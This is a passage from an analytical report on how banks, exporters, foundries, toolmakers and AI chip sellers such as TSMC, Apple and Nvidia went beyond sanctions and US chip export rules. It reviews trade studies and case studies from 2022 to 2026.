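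The 13 episodes with export restrictions fit that conclusion less well. Goods exports fell by 26 per cent and goods imports by 32 per cent, although the restrictions covered only a narrow set of exports and no imports. Unless military goods made up a quarter of Germany's exports to these countries, either exporters also gave up lawful sales or the conflicts that led to the sanctions reduced demand.

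### What banks did at home and abroad

Banks are the usual example of firms that restrict business more than sanctions require. German banks file unusually detailed monthly reports to the central bank on the assets they hold in each foreign country, and their foreign branches and subsidiaries report separately. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses these reports to follow eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015. After the European Union or the United Nations froze assets in a country, banks in Germany cut their positions there by 38 per cent.

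Efing and colleagues could not tell how much of the lost lending had been lawful, because the reports do not identify borrowers. Asset freezes usually name a limited number of people and organisations, so a cut of that size in lending to a whole country looks like de-risking. But a few state companies under sanctions can account for much of a small country's borrowing.

The banks' foreign offices, by contrast, did not reduce their positions on average. Those in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, increased theirs by 66 per cent. Weak demand in the target countries cannot explain this difference, because the researchers compared offices dealing with the same country in the same month. They suggest that banking groups may have moved lawful business to places with less paperwork. If so, the target country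 lost less than the 38 per cent implies, though probably not much less, because offices outside the task force held only 2.6 per cent of the foreign offices' assets in sanctioned countries.

The published version, Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), found that foreign offices increased their lending overall, even in some countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany but lacked strong institutions. The increase was larger at subsidiaries than at branches. EU sanctions bind a German bank's branches anywhere in the world, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company under local law. The banks seem to have paid much more attention to who could punish them than to whether European governments disapproved of the business.

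### Trade that fell before the sanctions came

The most direct evidence on anticipation comes from Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments imposed most of their trade sanctions within two months and promised more if the war continued, without saying which products would be next. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that promise alone reduced trade. It matches Russian customs records with the dates and product codes of import sanctions from nine authorities, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Taiwan. The sanctions covered about 72,000 combinations of product and supplying country, such as one type of pump from Germany.

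They then compared, month by month, the combinations about to come under sanctions with all the others. Their method removes the effects of anything that changed all of a country's sales to Russia in a given month, such as a consumer boycott, and anything that changed sales of a product from every country, such as a fall in Russian demand for pumps.

Trade with Russia in products sanctioned after April 2022 had started to fall many months before the sanctions. Shipments of the same products through countries friendly to Russia, such as China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, had also started to rise months before, so Russian buyers and their suppliers were preparing too. Firms could often guess which sanctions were coming because governments tended to sanction the same products at different times. Once one country had banned a type of pump, exporters elsewhere could expect their own government to follow.

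By the end of 2023, some sanctioning countries had still not banned products that at least one other country had sanctioned. Egorov and colleagues found that these countries' sales of those products to Russia fell too, though by less than sales that later came under sanctions. Together, the sanctions imposed after April 2022 and the threat of more reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half of its pre-war imports. Two-thirds of that, roughly $24 billion, was trade that no sanction ever covered. The threat reduced each of these flows only a little, but it applied to far more trade than the sanctions did.

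The timing supports the view that firms were anticipating sanctions. If they were, they should have become better at guessing which products were at risk as they saw more rounds of sanctions. With each wave, the early fall in trade in products that governments later banned became larger, and the fall in trade in products that they never banned became smaller. A general dislike of trading with Russia would not produce that pattern.

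The customs records do not show whether the buyer or the seller ended the trade. A Russian importer that expects a ban on German pumps may switch to Chinese ones early, and in that case the German seller loses a sale it wanted to make. Some of the $24 billion may also reflect confusion about existing rules. Many sanctions describe a product in words and give a code only as a guide, so an exporter could reasonably have feared that a rule already covered its goods. But the method cannot detect a threat that affected all trade equally, so Egorov and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound.

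Besedeš and colleagues found a similar decline in German data. In 13 of their 29 episodes, sanctions came an average of 3.6 months after the event that provoked them. During that gap, German exports of goods fell by 22 per cent, exports of services by 26 per cent and financial inflows by 52 per cent. The researchers note that the event itself, such as a massacre or an assassination, could have frightened firms off even if nobody expected sanctions. The fall in inflows may reflect investors keeping money out of Germany for fear of an asset freeze, rather than German caution.

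Trade may also be slow to return after sanctions end. Germany lifted its sanctions on six countries during the period, and Besedeš and colleagues found no rebound in any type of trade, while German imports of goods from those countries fell by a further 50 per cent. Six low-income countries are a small sample, but *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) found in worldwide data that trade was depressed both before sanctions and for about eight years after they ended. Slow recovery weakens one test of a firm's motive, which is whether it resumes sales once the government abandons a rule. If finding and checking the customer again is expensive, the firm may stay away even though the rule was its only reason for leaving.

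### When a threat increases trade

Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, reached the opposite result about threats. Using a gravity model and data on sanctions from 1960 to 2009, he found that trade between two countries fell when one imposed sanctions on the other but rose when it only threatened to. He suggests that firms in both countries were stockpiling before sanctions could take effect.

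Buyers and sellers can respond to the same threat in opposite ways, and trade figures show only the net effect. Suppose that buying a $30,000 chip a year before it is needed costs a company $12,000 in interest and lost value as newer chips come out. If going without the chip would cost $60,000, the company should buy early when the chance of a ban within the year exceeds 12,000 ÷ 60,000, or 20 per cent. In general, early buying is worthwhile when p > h/L, where p is the chance of a ban, h is the cost of holding the goods and L is the loss from not having them. A higher chance of a ban therefore increases demand just as some sellers are becoming nervous.

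Stockpiling should outweigh refusal when the goods keep their value, spare supply is available and the seller gets paid on delivery. The reverse should hold when the seller would still have obligations after the ban, as with a loan or a maintenance contract, or already has to worry about sanctions in force.

These conditions may explain much of the disagreement between Afesorgbor and Egorov and colleagues. Many of the threats in Afesorgbor's half-century of data were presumably made when trade was otherwise ordinary, so an exporter that hurried a shipment took little risk. By May 2022, any exporter to Russia faced difficult payments, rules that changed almost monthly and a hostile public. Method also matters, because Egorov and colleagues compared products with one another, and a rush to buy everything at once would not appear in their results. Part of Afesorgbor's result could also come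 from governments making more threats where trade is growing.

### Penalties against other firms

A firm might become more cautious after seeing another firm punished, even if the rules have not changed. In *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, Early and Peterson (2022) examined penalties imposed between 2003 and 2015 by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces most American sanctions. They found that US trade with sanctioned countries fell after OFAC penalised violators. During this period, the French bank BNP Paribas received a penalty of almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions. Efing and colleagues describe it as the largest ever in an American criminal case at the time.

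In *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (2024), Early and Peterson found that trade between sanctioned countries and countries other than the United States also fell after American penalties, even when the penalised firm came from neither trading country. On this evidence, a fine on a French bank could reduce trade between Brazil and Iran.

Both studies measured total trade, so a decline could include illegal sales that penalties are meant to stop as well as lawful sales that firms gave up out of caution. The second study is better evidence of overcompliance, because much third-country trade with sanctioned states is outside American law. It still shows only a correlation. Washington may impose more penalties in years when it is also pressing foreign governments and banks in other ways to isolate a country, and that pressure would reduce trade too.

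If the same holds for export controls, the penalties against Applied Materials and Bosch should have led other suppliers to give up lawful Chinese business. Those cases came in 2026, so there are not yet several years of trade data that could show their effect.

### The exits from Russia and the trade in medicine

Many Western companies left Russia in 2022 although no sanction required them to. McDonald's, for example, sold its Russian restaurants. Their motives were mixed. *The Russia-Ukraine war and the EU's financial sanctions response*, by the German law firm Hengeler Mueller, reported that banks were leaving or cutting their exposure partly because of actual or expected sanctions and Russian countermeasures, and partly for "purely reputational concerns". In Stępień and Truskolaski's survey, ethical motives were the strongest.

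These exits are therefore weaker evidence of anticipation than one might expect from their number. They also cost most companies' home economies little. ESCP (2026), a European business school, reports that Russia took only 1.3 per cent of French exports by value before the war, and that the EU's export bans cost French exporters little overall. The estimates by Egorov and colleagues mostly exclude the exits, because their method removes any change that affected all of a country's sales to Russia equally.

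Governments usually want trade in food and medicine to continue under sanctions and normally exempt it, so a fall in that trade suggests a cause other than the formal rules. Afesorgbor (2016), an earlier version of the same study, found that sanctions also reduced trade in essential products. The 2019 version found that imposed sanctions reduced trade in food and medicine while threats raised it, as with other goods. One explanation is overcompliance by a bank or shipping company that refuses anything connected with the country, which leaves a drug maker with a lawful order but no way to get paid. But a country under sanctions also earns less foreign currency and may buy less medicine for that reason. Trade totals cannot separate the two explanations, and some of the older embargoes in the data also covered food.

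The November 2026 chip rule could run into the same problem, because sellers that refuse chips to any neocloud with Chinese tenants also shut out the recommender systems that BIS chose to exempt.

### How far the findings apply to chips

Classic financial sanctions list people and organisations and depend on banks to carry them out. The measures that Egorov and colleagues studied, however, were mostly bans on exporting listed products to Russia, with exceptions and licences, and they tightened in stages as exporters tried to guess the next stage. AI chip controls have worked in much the same way since 2022, so this study is a better guide to chips than the work on banks. Peterson, in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, studied goods even closer to chips and found that relevant US sanctions were associated with lower exports of dual-use goods from third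 countries to the target. In the chip trade, the foreign direct product rule makes much of that restraint compulsory.

Technical thresholds should reduce overcompliance by chip designers. Nvidia knows the TPP of its own chips exactly and can design one that falls below the limit, whereas a bank often cannot be sure who ultimately owns its customer. Under the data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule, however, an operator may know only roughly how much of its computing power goes to Chinese-headquartered companies, and the chip seller may hardly know at all. For cloud companies and their suppliers, the control now resembles a financial sanction, so the findings on banks are more relevant.

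High margins, like clear thresholds, give chip designers less reason to overcomply, and China is worth far more to chip sellers than Russia was to French exporters. A chip designer would therefore probably make a smaller voluntary cut than the German banks' 38 per cent. That figure may be about right for resellers, server assemblers and lenders, which make little profit on each deal.

The number of firms matters too. Crozet and Hinz could average over thousands of exporters, so one unusually cautious company made little difference. In AI chips, a single designer supplies much of the market and a single foundry makes most of the chips, so one decision by either can move the total. An average from Russian trade is therefore a poor guide to what one such company will do. Its refusal would also do more damage, because a Chinese buyer cannot easily find another supplier of equal quality. And officials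 can telephone a handful of companies far more easily than 5,746 of them, so a refusal that looks like a guess about future rules is more likely than in the Russian case to be a response to a request.

The findings on timing probably carry over best to AI export controls, but they apply differently to chips and computing time. Buyers can stockpile chips, so the threat of a ban should bring in early orders, as Afesorgbor found for trade in general. The same threat should discourage operators from signing long contracts with Chinese tenants, because computing time can't be stored. Customs records would show the extra chips but not the drop in contracts, so a study that relied on those records could conclude that the threat had only increased trade.

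## How have foundries and makers of chip tools and software acted ahead of the rules?

Chipmaking depends on so few companies that press reports, official documents and company filings allow a closer look at individual decisions, whereas trade totals cannot show why a particular firm stopped selling. Seven cases since October 2022 are known well enough to compare how far each firm went beyond the law and how long it held back sales.

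### TSMC and Biren, October 2022

In 2022 TSMC was making two AI chips, the BR100 and the slower BR104, for the Shanghai designer Biren on a 7-nanometre process. The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* quotes the data limit, which was 600 gigabytes a second.

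Early reports said TSMC and Biren agreed that both of Biren's chips fell below the limits, according to eeNews Analog's *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion*. Days later TSMC stopped production. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported, from one unnamed source, that TSMC had stopped supplying the chips before deciding whether the rule covered them. The source linked the decision to public information that Biren's products outperformed Nvidia's A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Some of that information came from Biren, which had announced on 9 September that even the BR104 beat the A100 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, according to Jon Peddie Research.

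The legal limits did not depend on benchmark results, but by Biren's own specifications, the BR100 originally exchanged data at 640 gigabytes a second, which was over the limit. Biren then switched off one of the chip's eight links to other chips, cutting the rate to 576, just under the limit. TechNode (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that Alibaba was also redesigning its chips, and that a Biren engineer thought there were several ways to calculate the rate.

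TSMC therefore probably needed a licence to make the original BR100, so stopping that chip was ordinary compliance. The 576-gigabyte version is harder to judge. The BR100 consists of several smaller pieces of silicon in one package, and SemiAnalysis notes that the rule did not say whether the limit applied to each piece or to the finished package. If it applied to each piece, the data passing between pieces might count, in which case removing one outside link would not have been enough. A foundry unsure which reading was right might reasonably wait. If TSMC kept refusing the redesigned chip or the BR104 after finding them lawful, it was overcomplying.

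There is no sign that BIS privately ordered the halt. The Commerce Department would not discuss individual companies, but it told Bloomberg that BIS had been making "a vigorous outreach effort" since the rule came out, so officials were talking to the industry.

In November 2022 Biren still hoped that TSMC would make the slower version of its chip. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) put Biren on the list on 17 October 2023, after which TSMC needed a licence to supply the company, whatever the chip's speed. New chip rules issued the same day also dropped the data-transfer limit. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted them as a warning to developers not to bother with powerful chips for the Chinese market, because "the rules will catch up". A foundry that held back in 2022 because it feared wider controls would have been right to expect them.

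### Toolmakers' staff in China, October 2022

From 12 October 2022, new US export controls also required American citizens, green-card holders and American companies to get a licence before delivering or servicing chipmaking equipment at Chinese plants that made advanced chips, even when the equipment itself was outside US jurisdiction. The rule counted flash memory, which stores data in phones, as advanced if it had 128 or more layers of cells. That covered Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest memory-chip maker.

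Three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began withdrawing staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days of the new US controls. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* could not establish which restriction had prompted the withdrawal. BIS had also just added YMTC to its Unverified List of companies whose use of American goods it has been unable to check. Most of the withdrawal was compulsory. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the three had also stopped supplying YMTC with equipment for memory of 128 layers or more, for which BIS had a presumption of denying licences. The same firms kept supplying the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which had a one-year exemption.

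ASML, the Dutch company which makes the lithography machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon, went further. In an internal memo described in *Tech war* (Pan, Cao and Qu), it asked its American staff not to serve any customer in China, directly or indirectly, until further notice, while it worked out which plants the rule affected. Many Chinese plants made only older chips, so the instruction covered a good deal of lawful work. But ASML could presumably send Dutch engineers instead, so it may have lost little business.

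KLA's restrictions were much closer to what the rule required. S&P Global reported that KLA stopped servicing only the production lines that made advanced chips. Both companies were reacting to the same rule in the same month, and the difference may simply be that KLA knew sooner which of its customers' lines were affected.

The law gave firms a reason to withdraw before checking which plants the rules covered. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) confirms that the licence requirement applied even to people who did not know that a plant made advanced chips. An engineer sent to such a plant could therefore break the law by accident.

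BIS published its first answers to questions about the rule on 28 October, more than two weeks after the restrictions on Americans took effect. The answers narrowed the rule by treating each building as a separate plant, so an engineer could, after checking, work on older chips next door to an advanced line. BIS also said the restrictions did not cover clerical staff or people who only carried out someone else's decision to ship, unless they knew of a violation. Export Practitioner (2023), a trade journal, printed a remark, apparently by an official, that the restriction had "surprised a lot of people" and that the government had not meant to target "the billing clerk".

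By then many Americans had left. In *Just the Facts*, a note on the answers, the law firm ArentFox Schiff doubted that the rule had required all the departures. It also doubted that every company with a special authorisation to keep its American staff had needed one.

Applied Materials was among the toolmakers that estimated the cost of the regulations. According to S&P Global, it expected them to cut its sales by about $400 million, give or take $150 million, in a quarter when it still forecast sales of around $6.4 billion. That is roughly 6 per cent of what it would otherwise have sold. The estimate combines sales the company could no longer make with any it chose not to make, and the first group was probably much larger.

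### Apple and YMTC, 2022 to 2026

Apple had spent months testing YMTC's 128-layer flash memory for the iPhone, and the chips had passed, according to Cao in *Apple drops China’s YMTC as memory chip supplier amid US trade sanctions*. Apple had considered buying as much as 40 per cent of the flash memory for all its iPhones from YMTC, but Nikkei Asia reported on 17 October 2022 that it had suspended its plan to use the chips.

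The South China Morning Post noted that the restrictions did not directly forbid American companies from putting Chinese chips in their products. Export controls govern what a company sends to a Chinese chipmaker, while Apple wanted to buy chips from one.

Apple had at least three reasons to back out when it did. The first was the prospect of a new rule. Export Compliance Daily's *Apple Suspends Plans to Buy YMTC Chips, Report Says* (2022) explained that BIS could move YMTC from the Unverified List to the much stricter Entity List if officials could not complete a check within 60 days. BIS did put YMTC on the Entity List that December. The second was pressure from Congress, where Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, had publicly warned Apple against the purchase. The third was commercial. YMTC had just lost the engineers and new machines it relied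 on, and Apple, which ships hundreds of millions of phones, could hardly depend on it for two-fifths of their storage.

In a July 2026 letter to Apple, published by Senator Schumer's office (2026), seven senators recalled that the company had "thought better of it" in 2022 after congressional scrutiny. The senators have an interest in believing that their warnings work, and they relied on press reports for this point, but their explanation fits the timing.

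They wrote because Apple was reconsidering. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Apple was negotiating with YMTC and with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes the working memory that computers and phones use to run programs. Memory was scarce after manufacturers shifted production towards AI servers, and Apple had already raised Mac and iPad prices.

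The law had become stricter since 2022. YMTC was now on the Entity List, and the Pentagon had designated both firms as Chinese military companies, but neither step prohibits ordinary purchases. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* that an American company needs a licence to share product information with either firm, and that it would have to share such information for a customised part but not for a standard one. Apple's chief operating officer said that memory does not need much customisation.

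Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in August 2026 that the administration opposed the purchase and that he had told Apple so "plainly". He was pressing Apple without issuing an order. Apple had tried to address the risk of a future rule by asking the Commerce Department for an assurance that it would not put CXMT on the Entity List.

No law required Apple to refuse Chinese memory in 2022, and its refusal lasted nearly four years before new talks began. If Apple had stayed away only because it feared a listing or a senator's anger, it would have had even more reason to stay away in 2026. But by then, going without Chinese memory had become more expensive.

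### Used tools and AI chips, 2024

Chipmakers regularly sell old machines to dealers, and Chinese makers of older chips are keen buyers. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory companies, were storing used machines in warehouses instead of selling them, because they feared that later buyers would send the machines to China, which would anger Washington. A sale to a Korean dealer would not normally have needed an American licence, and many resales of older tools to plants outside the controls would not have needed one either.

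Both companies also ran large plants in China, and since October 2022 they had depended on American permission to bring in new equipment. Selling second-hand machines was worth little to them compared with that permission. The step was probably voluntary, but it looks at least as much like an effort to stay on good terms with officials as a guess about the next rule.

TSMC's second halt looked voluntary for about two days, until Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent the company a letter requiring it. On 8 November 2024 the Financial Times had reported that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would stop making their AI chips at 7 nanometres and finer from 11 November. The published rules still allowed TSMC to make such chips if they were below the performance limits, so the halt had seemed to go beyond the law.

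The month before the letter, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC-made chip inside an AI processor from Huawei, which TSMC could not lawfully supply. TSMC alerted the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to the Chinese design company that had apparently placed the order. It had good reason to be more careful with similar customers and might have stopped supplying some of them without a letter, but once the letter arrived, any halt within its terms was compliance rather than overcompliance.

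Two months later BIS addressed the concern behind the letter publicly in the foundry due diligence rule, which it described as a response to public requests for further due diligence procedures. Foundries could overcome the rule's presumption, so the rule may have left TSMC with more freedom than the letter had. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), quoted a source who said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process just before 19 November 2026. Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it.

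### Design software, May to July 2025

Almost every advanced chip is designed with software from Synopsys, Cadence or the German group Siemens. In late May 2025 BIS told the three companies by letter, without issuing a public rule, that they now needed a licence to supply chip-design software to customers in China. Cadence and Synopsys disclosed their letters to investors within days, because China brought in about 12 per cent of Cadence's revenue and 16 per cent of Synopsys's.

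Synopsys read its letter as a broad ban on selling products and services in China. It told staff to stop taking Chinese orders and withdrew its financial forecast. On 2 July BIS cancelled the requirement as part of a trade truce between Washington and Beijing, and the three companies began restoring access at once.

The halt lasted between five and six weeks. It hardly went beyond what BIS had demanded, although Synopsys may have cut off some support that the letter did not cover while its lawyers worked out the details. The companies returned quickly because they had wanted the business all along and did not need to spend a long time rebuilding trust or find new customers. Software sales are also easier to resume than foundry orders, which take months to pass through a factory.

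### TSMC and Samsung since November 2026

BIS filed its latest rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. TSMC then told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. According to the Reuters report, TSMC's guidance generally limits Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only if their chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one fast unit. Staff must also look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages the chips and how the chips are shipped. Orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia get the same checks.

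Samsung acted more narrowly, or at least less visibly. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, summarised a Financial Times report that named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung had stopped only some of their chip shipments, and nobody had confirmed how many.

Neither company seems to have acted before the rule required it. Chinese designers had 7-nanometre access until the rule took effect, and both foundries told customers they would pause shipments while they applied for licences, according to 이 (2026), *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*, in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. A firm that applies for a licence still wants the sale. The case is about how far foundries go beyond an existing rule.

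The rule requires the main halt, because TSMC can no longer clear a Chinese designer's chip by examining the design. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

The same reasoning covers most of the phone and car chips, which at first looked like collateral damage from nervous foundries. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, pointed out that the rule covers processes about a decade old, which are used to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. Foundries used to be able to show that such a chip was not for AI, but they now need a licence for any Chinese designer without approved or authorised status, however harmless the chip. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably grant licences for consumer phone chips, but that the delay could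 seriously disrupt production. If so, the disruption comes from the rule and the speed of BIS's licensing, and a foundry could not lawfully avoid it.

The presumption does not apply to 28-nanometre chips, so the ban on advanced packaging for them appears to be TSMC's own addition. The ban is meant to stop customers from joining many modest chips into one powerful processor, which would be controlled if it crossed the performance limits, whatever process its chips came from. But because the ban covers all such packaging, it also shuts out Chinese designs that are nowhere near those limits. The ban on high-bandwidth memory overlaps more with existing law, because BIS has controlled that memory separately since December 2024.

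The wider checks are partly necessary because the rule depends on where a designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and TSMC cannot determine that without asking who owns the company. Asking about major shareholders is ordinary diligence. Turning away a Taiwanese designer because a Chinese fund owns 10% of it would be overcompliance, but so far no report has shown TSMC doing this.

Holding back orders from non-Chinese designers is the clearest candidate for overcompliance. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, says that TSMC delayed some of these orders along with Chinese ones while it checked them against the new rule. Whether the law required the delay depends on where the designer is:

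| Designer without approved status | What a foundry needs before shipping a 16-nanometre chip | Would a hold go beyond the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, or with a Chinese ultimate parent | A licence, unless the designer is authorised | No |
| Based in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | A licence, unless the designer is authorised | No |
| Based elsewhere, with no parent in any of these places or another country of concern | Proof of authorised status, or a technical check by the foundry or an approved packager | Yes, if it lasts longer than the proof or check takes |

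Foundries have a further reason to be careful with designers in the last group. Under the 2025 foundry rule, designers from Taiwan and many US allies counted as authorised without applying. This arrangement was due to end in April 2026, but BIS (2026) extended it to 31 December. After that, according to ArentFox Schiff, a designer keeps authorised status for only 180 days after it applies for full approval. Chips made with these processes spend roughly two or three months in the factory, so an order placed in late November may not be ready to ship until after the deadline. If TSMC is holding orders from designers that have not applied, it is taking little risk, because it is anticipating a requirement with a known date.

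The foundries may also have gone further than the rule required with chips already in transit. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule has a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments that were on their way when it took effect. If the foundries recalled or stopped those shipments, they gave up sales that the rule allowed them to complete. The reports do not give the dates of individual shipments.

The pause began little more than two weeks ago. If TSMC releases the non-Chinese orders within a few weeks, the pause will look like the toolmakers' withdrawal of 2022, a broad halt while a firm works out who is covered. Orders still on hold next summer without a licence requirement would be much stronger evidence of lasting overcompliance.

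### How many of the voluntary steps were voluntary?

| Case | What lay behind it | What went beyond the law | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Biren, 2022 | A new public rule that was hard to apply | Possibly the slower and redesigned chips | Less than a year before a licence became compulsory |
| Toolmakers' staff, 2022 | A new public rule | ASML's bar on Americans serving any Chinese customer | Open-ended; BIS clarified the rule after 16 days |
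| Apple and YMTC, 2022 | Open pressure from Congress, and doubts about supply | The whole refusal | Nearly four years |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, 2024 | Dependence on American permission | Most of the unsold tools | Open-ended |
| TSMC's AI chip halt, 2024 | A private letter | Little | Two months until a public rule replaced it |
| Design software, 2025 | Private letters, soon disclosed | Little | Five to six weeks |
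| TSMC and Samsung, 2026 | A new public rule | Packaging limits, and perhaps holds on non-Chinese designers | Since 19 November |

The press first reported four of these steps as companies' own decisions: TSMC's two halts, Apple's withdrawal and the Korean firms' hoarding of used tools. One of the four turned out to have a government order behind it. The sample is small, and more of the four may have had orders behind them, because BIS does not publish its letters. Reuters learned of TSMC's letter from sources, and the software makers disclosed theirs because investors needed to know. A letter to an unlisted firm, or one about a small part of a large firm's sales, could stay secret for years.

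Private orders also make companies look better at anticipating rules than they are. TSMC's halt in November 2024 came two months before a public rule on the same subject, so an observer who didn't know about the private letter would have credited the company with foresight. The software makers stopped and restarted without any public rule. When a large chip company suddenly halts business, an outsider should check its next securities filing and wait a few weeks for more reliable reporting before concluding that the company was guessing about future policy.

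Only Apple and the Korean memory makers plainly refused business that no rule or order covered at the time, and both gave up little by doing so. Apple could buy flash memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia instead, and selling used machines is a sideline for the Korean companies, which earn their money from memory chips. TSMC's Chinese AI customers were worth far more to it than a stock of used machines, and it kept making chips for some of them until the day the law changed.

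## How have sellers, renters and financers of AI computing acted ahead of the rules?

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that TSMC makes. For three years it built chips for Chinese buyers that fell just inside the export limits, and replaced them when the limits changed. It began turning away lawful customers on a large scale only in 2026. Its resellers and the banks that lend to data centres also became cautious that year, some of them more so than Nvidia.

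### Chips built to fit under the limit

Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips to stay under the October 2022 rule's limit on data exchange, but kept most of the chips' computing power. When BIS dropped that limit a year later and controlled computing power alone, Nvidia cut the computing power instead.

| Chip for China | Based on | What Nvidia cut | The limit it avoided | What ended free sale |
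|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Data exchange, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | 600 gigabytes a second | The October 2023 rule |
| H800 | H100 | Data exchange, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second | 600 gigabytes a second | The October 2023 rule |
| H20 | H100 | TPP, from about 15,800 to 2,368 | A TPP of 2,400 | A private BIS order in April 2025 |

BIS had tried to guard against this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the October 2023 rule made exporters notify the government before selling certain chips just below the main limit of 4,800. The H20 was weak enough to escape that requirement too. It also had fast memory, which the rule did not limit and which matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions.

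*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) describes such products as chips that Nvidia created "to circumvent US rules". That is a fair account of their purpose, but the sales were lawful. Nvidia had plenty of warning that they might not stay lawful. The press expected BIS to update the rules at least once a year. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control the new chip the next day, but BIS took sixteen months to control the H20.

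Those sixteen months explain why Nvidia did not hold back even though it expected a rule. It could keep the money from every H20 it had delivered, and its main risk was unsold stock. When the order came in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on H20s and parts that hardly anyone outside China wanted. It had already sold about the same value of H20s in that quarter alone.

### Why the same firm turned customers away

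Nvidia could be sure that an H20 was below the limit. By 2026 it was selling its best chips in South-East Asia, where whether a sale was legal depended on who owned the buyer and where the chips went after delivery. Nvidia had to rely on what the buyer told it about both.

Refusing doubtful buyers overseas also cost Nvidia less than refusing to sell H20s to Chinese companies would have. Nvidia had no other market for the H20s, but a server it withholds from a doubtful buyer in Singapore can go to a customer in Texas, probably at the same price. Nvidia could therefore keep selling compliant cards to China while restricting business elsewhere, and it did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, described China as having two routes to Nvidia's computing power in November 2026, which were buying compliant cards and renting abroad. Nvidia was by then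 restricting the rentals.

Washington had long accepted the Malaysian data centres that serve Chinese AI companies. Michael Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* that they resulted mostly from a system the US government had chosen. As long as officials accepted the data centres, Nvidia had little reason to refuse their operators' orders.

### The white list, July 2026

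Nvidia reportedly became stricter about its buyers as investigators found more diversion. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused one of Supermicro's founders and two of its staff of using a South-East Asian company to get about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips into China. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* then relayed a Financial Times report, citing three people, that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers and stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers there were not on the list, though they could reapply if they made changes.

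At the time, sellers needed a licence for a buyer with a Chinese parent but not, as BIS enforced the rules, for a Malaysian or Japanese company buying for its own use. The excluded customers probably came from both groups. After the May guidance, Crowell & Moring had advised exporters to find out who ultimately owned each buyer, and any seller that did so would have dropped some customers because the law required it. The Next Web suggests that honest operators could also lose their place because of a shareholder they could not easily explain. The law did not require sellers to refuse these operators.

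The number of excluded firms is a poor measure of the size of the effect. The Financial Times did not report how many buyers remained, and a few large operators probably bought most of the chips. If the excluded half of Nvidia's buyers had bought only a tenth of the chips, excluding them would have had little effect on its sales.

Nvidia tightened its restrictions after pressure from Washington, which The Next Web calls "a government that would rather not write the list itself". Refusing lawful buyers still counts as overcompliance, but Nvidia was responding to what officials wanted at the time more than guessing at a future rule. An excluded buyer was in some ways worse off than one that needed a licence, because BIS publishes its licensing policy and has to answer an application, while Nvidia had not published its criteria.

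### The 51 per cent condition, November 2026

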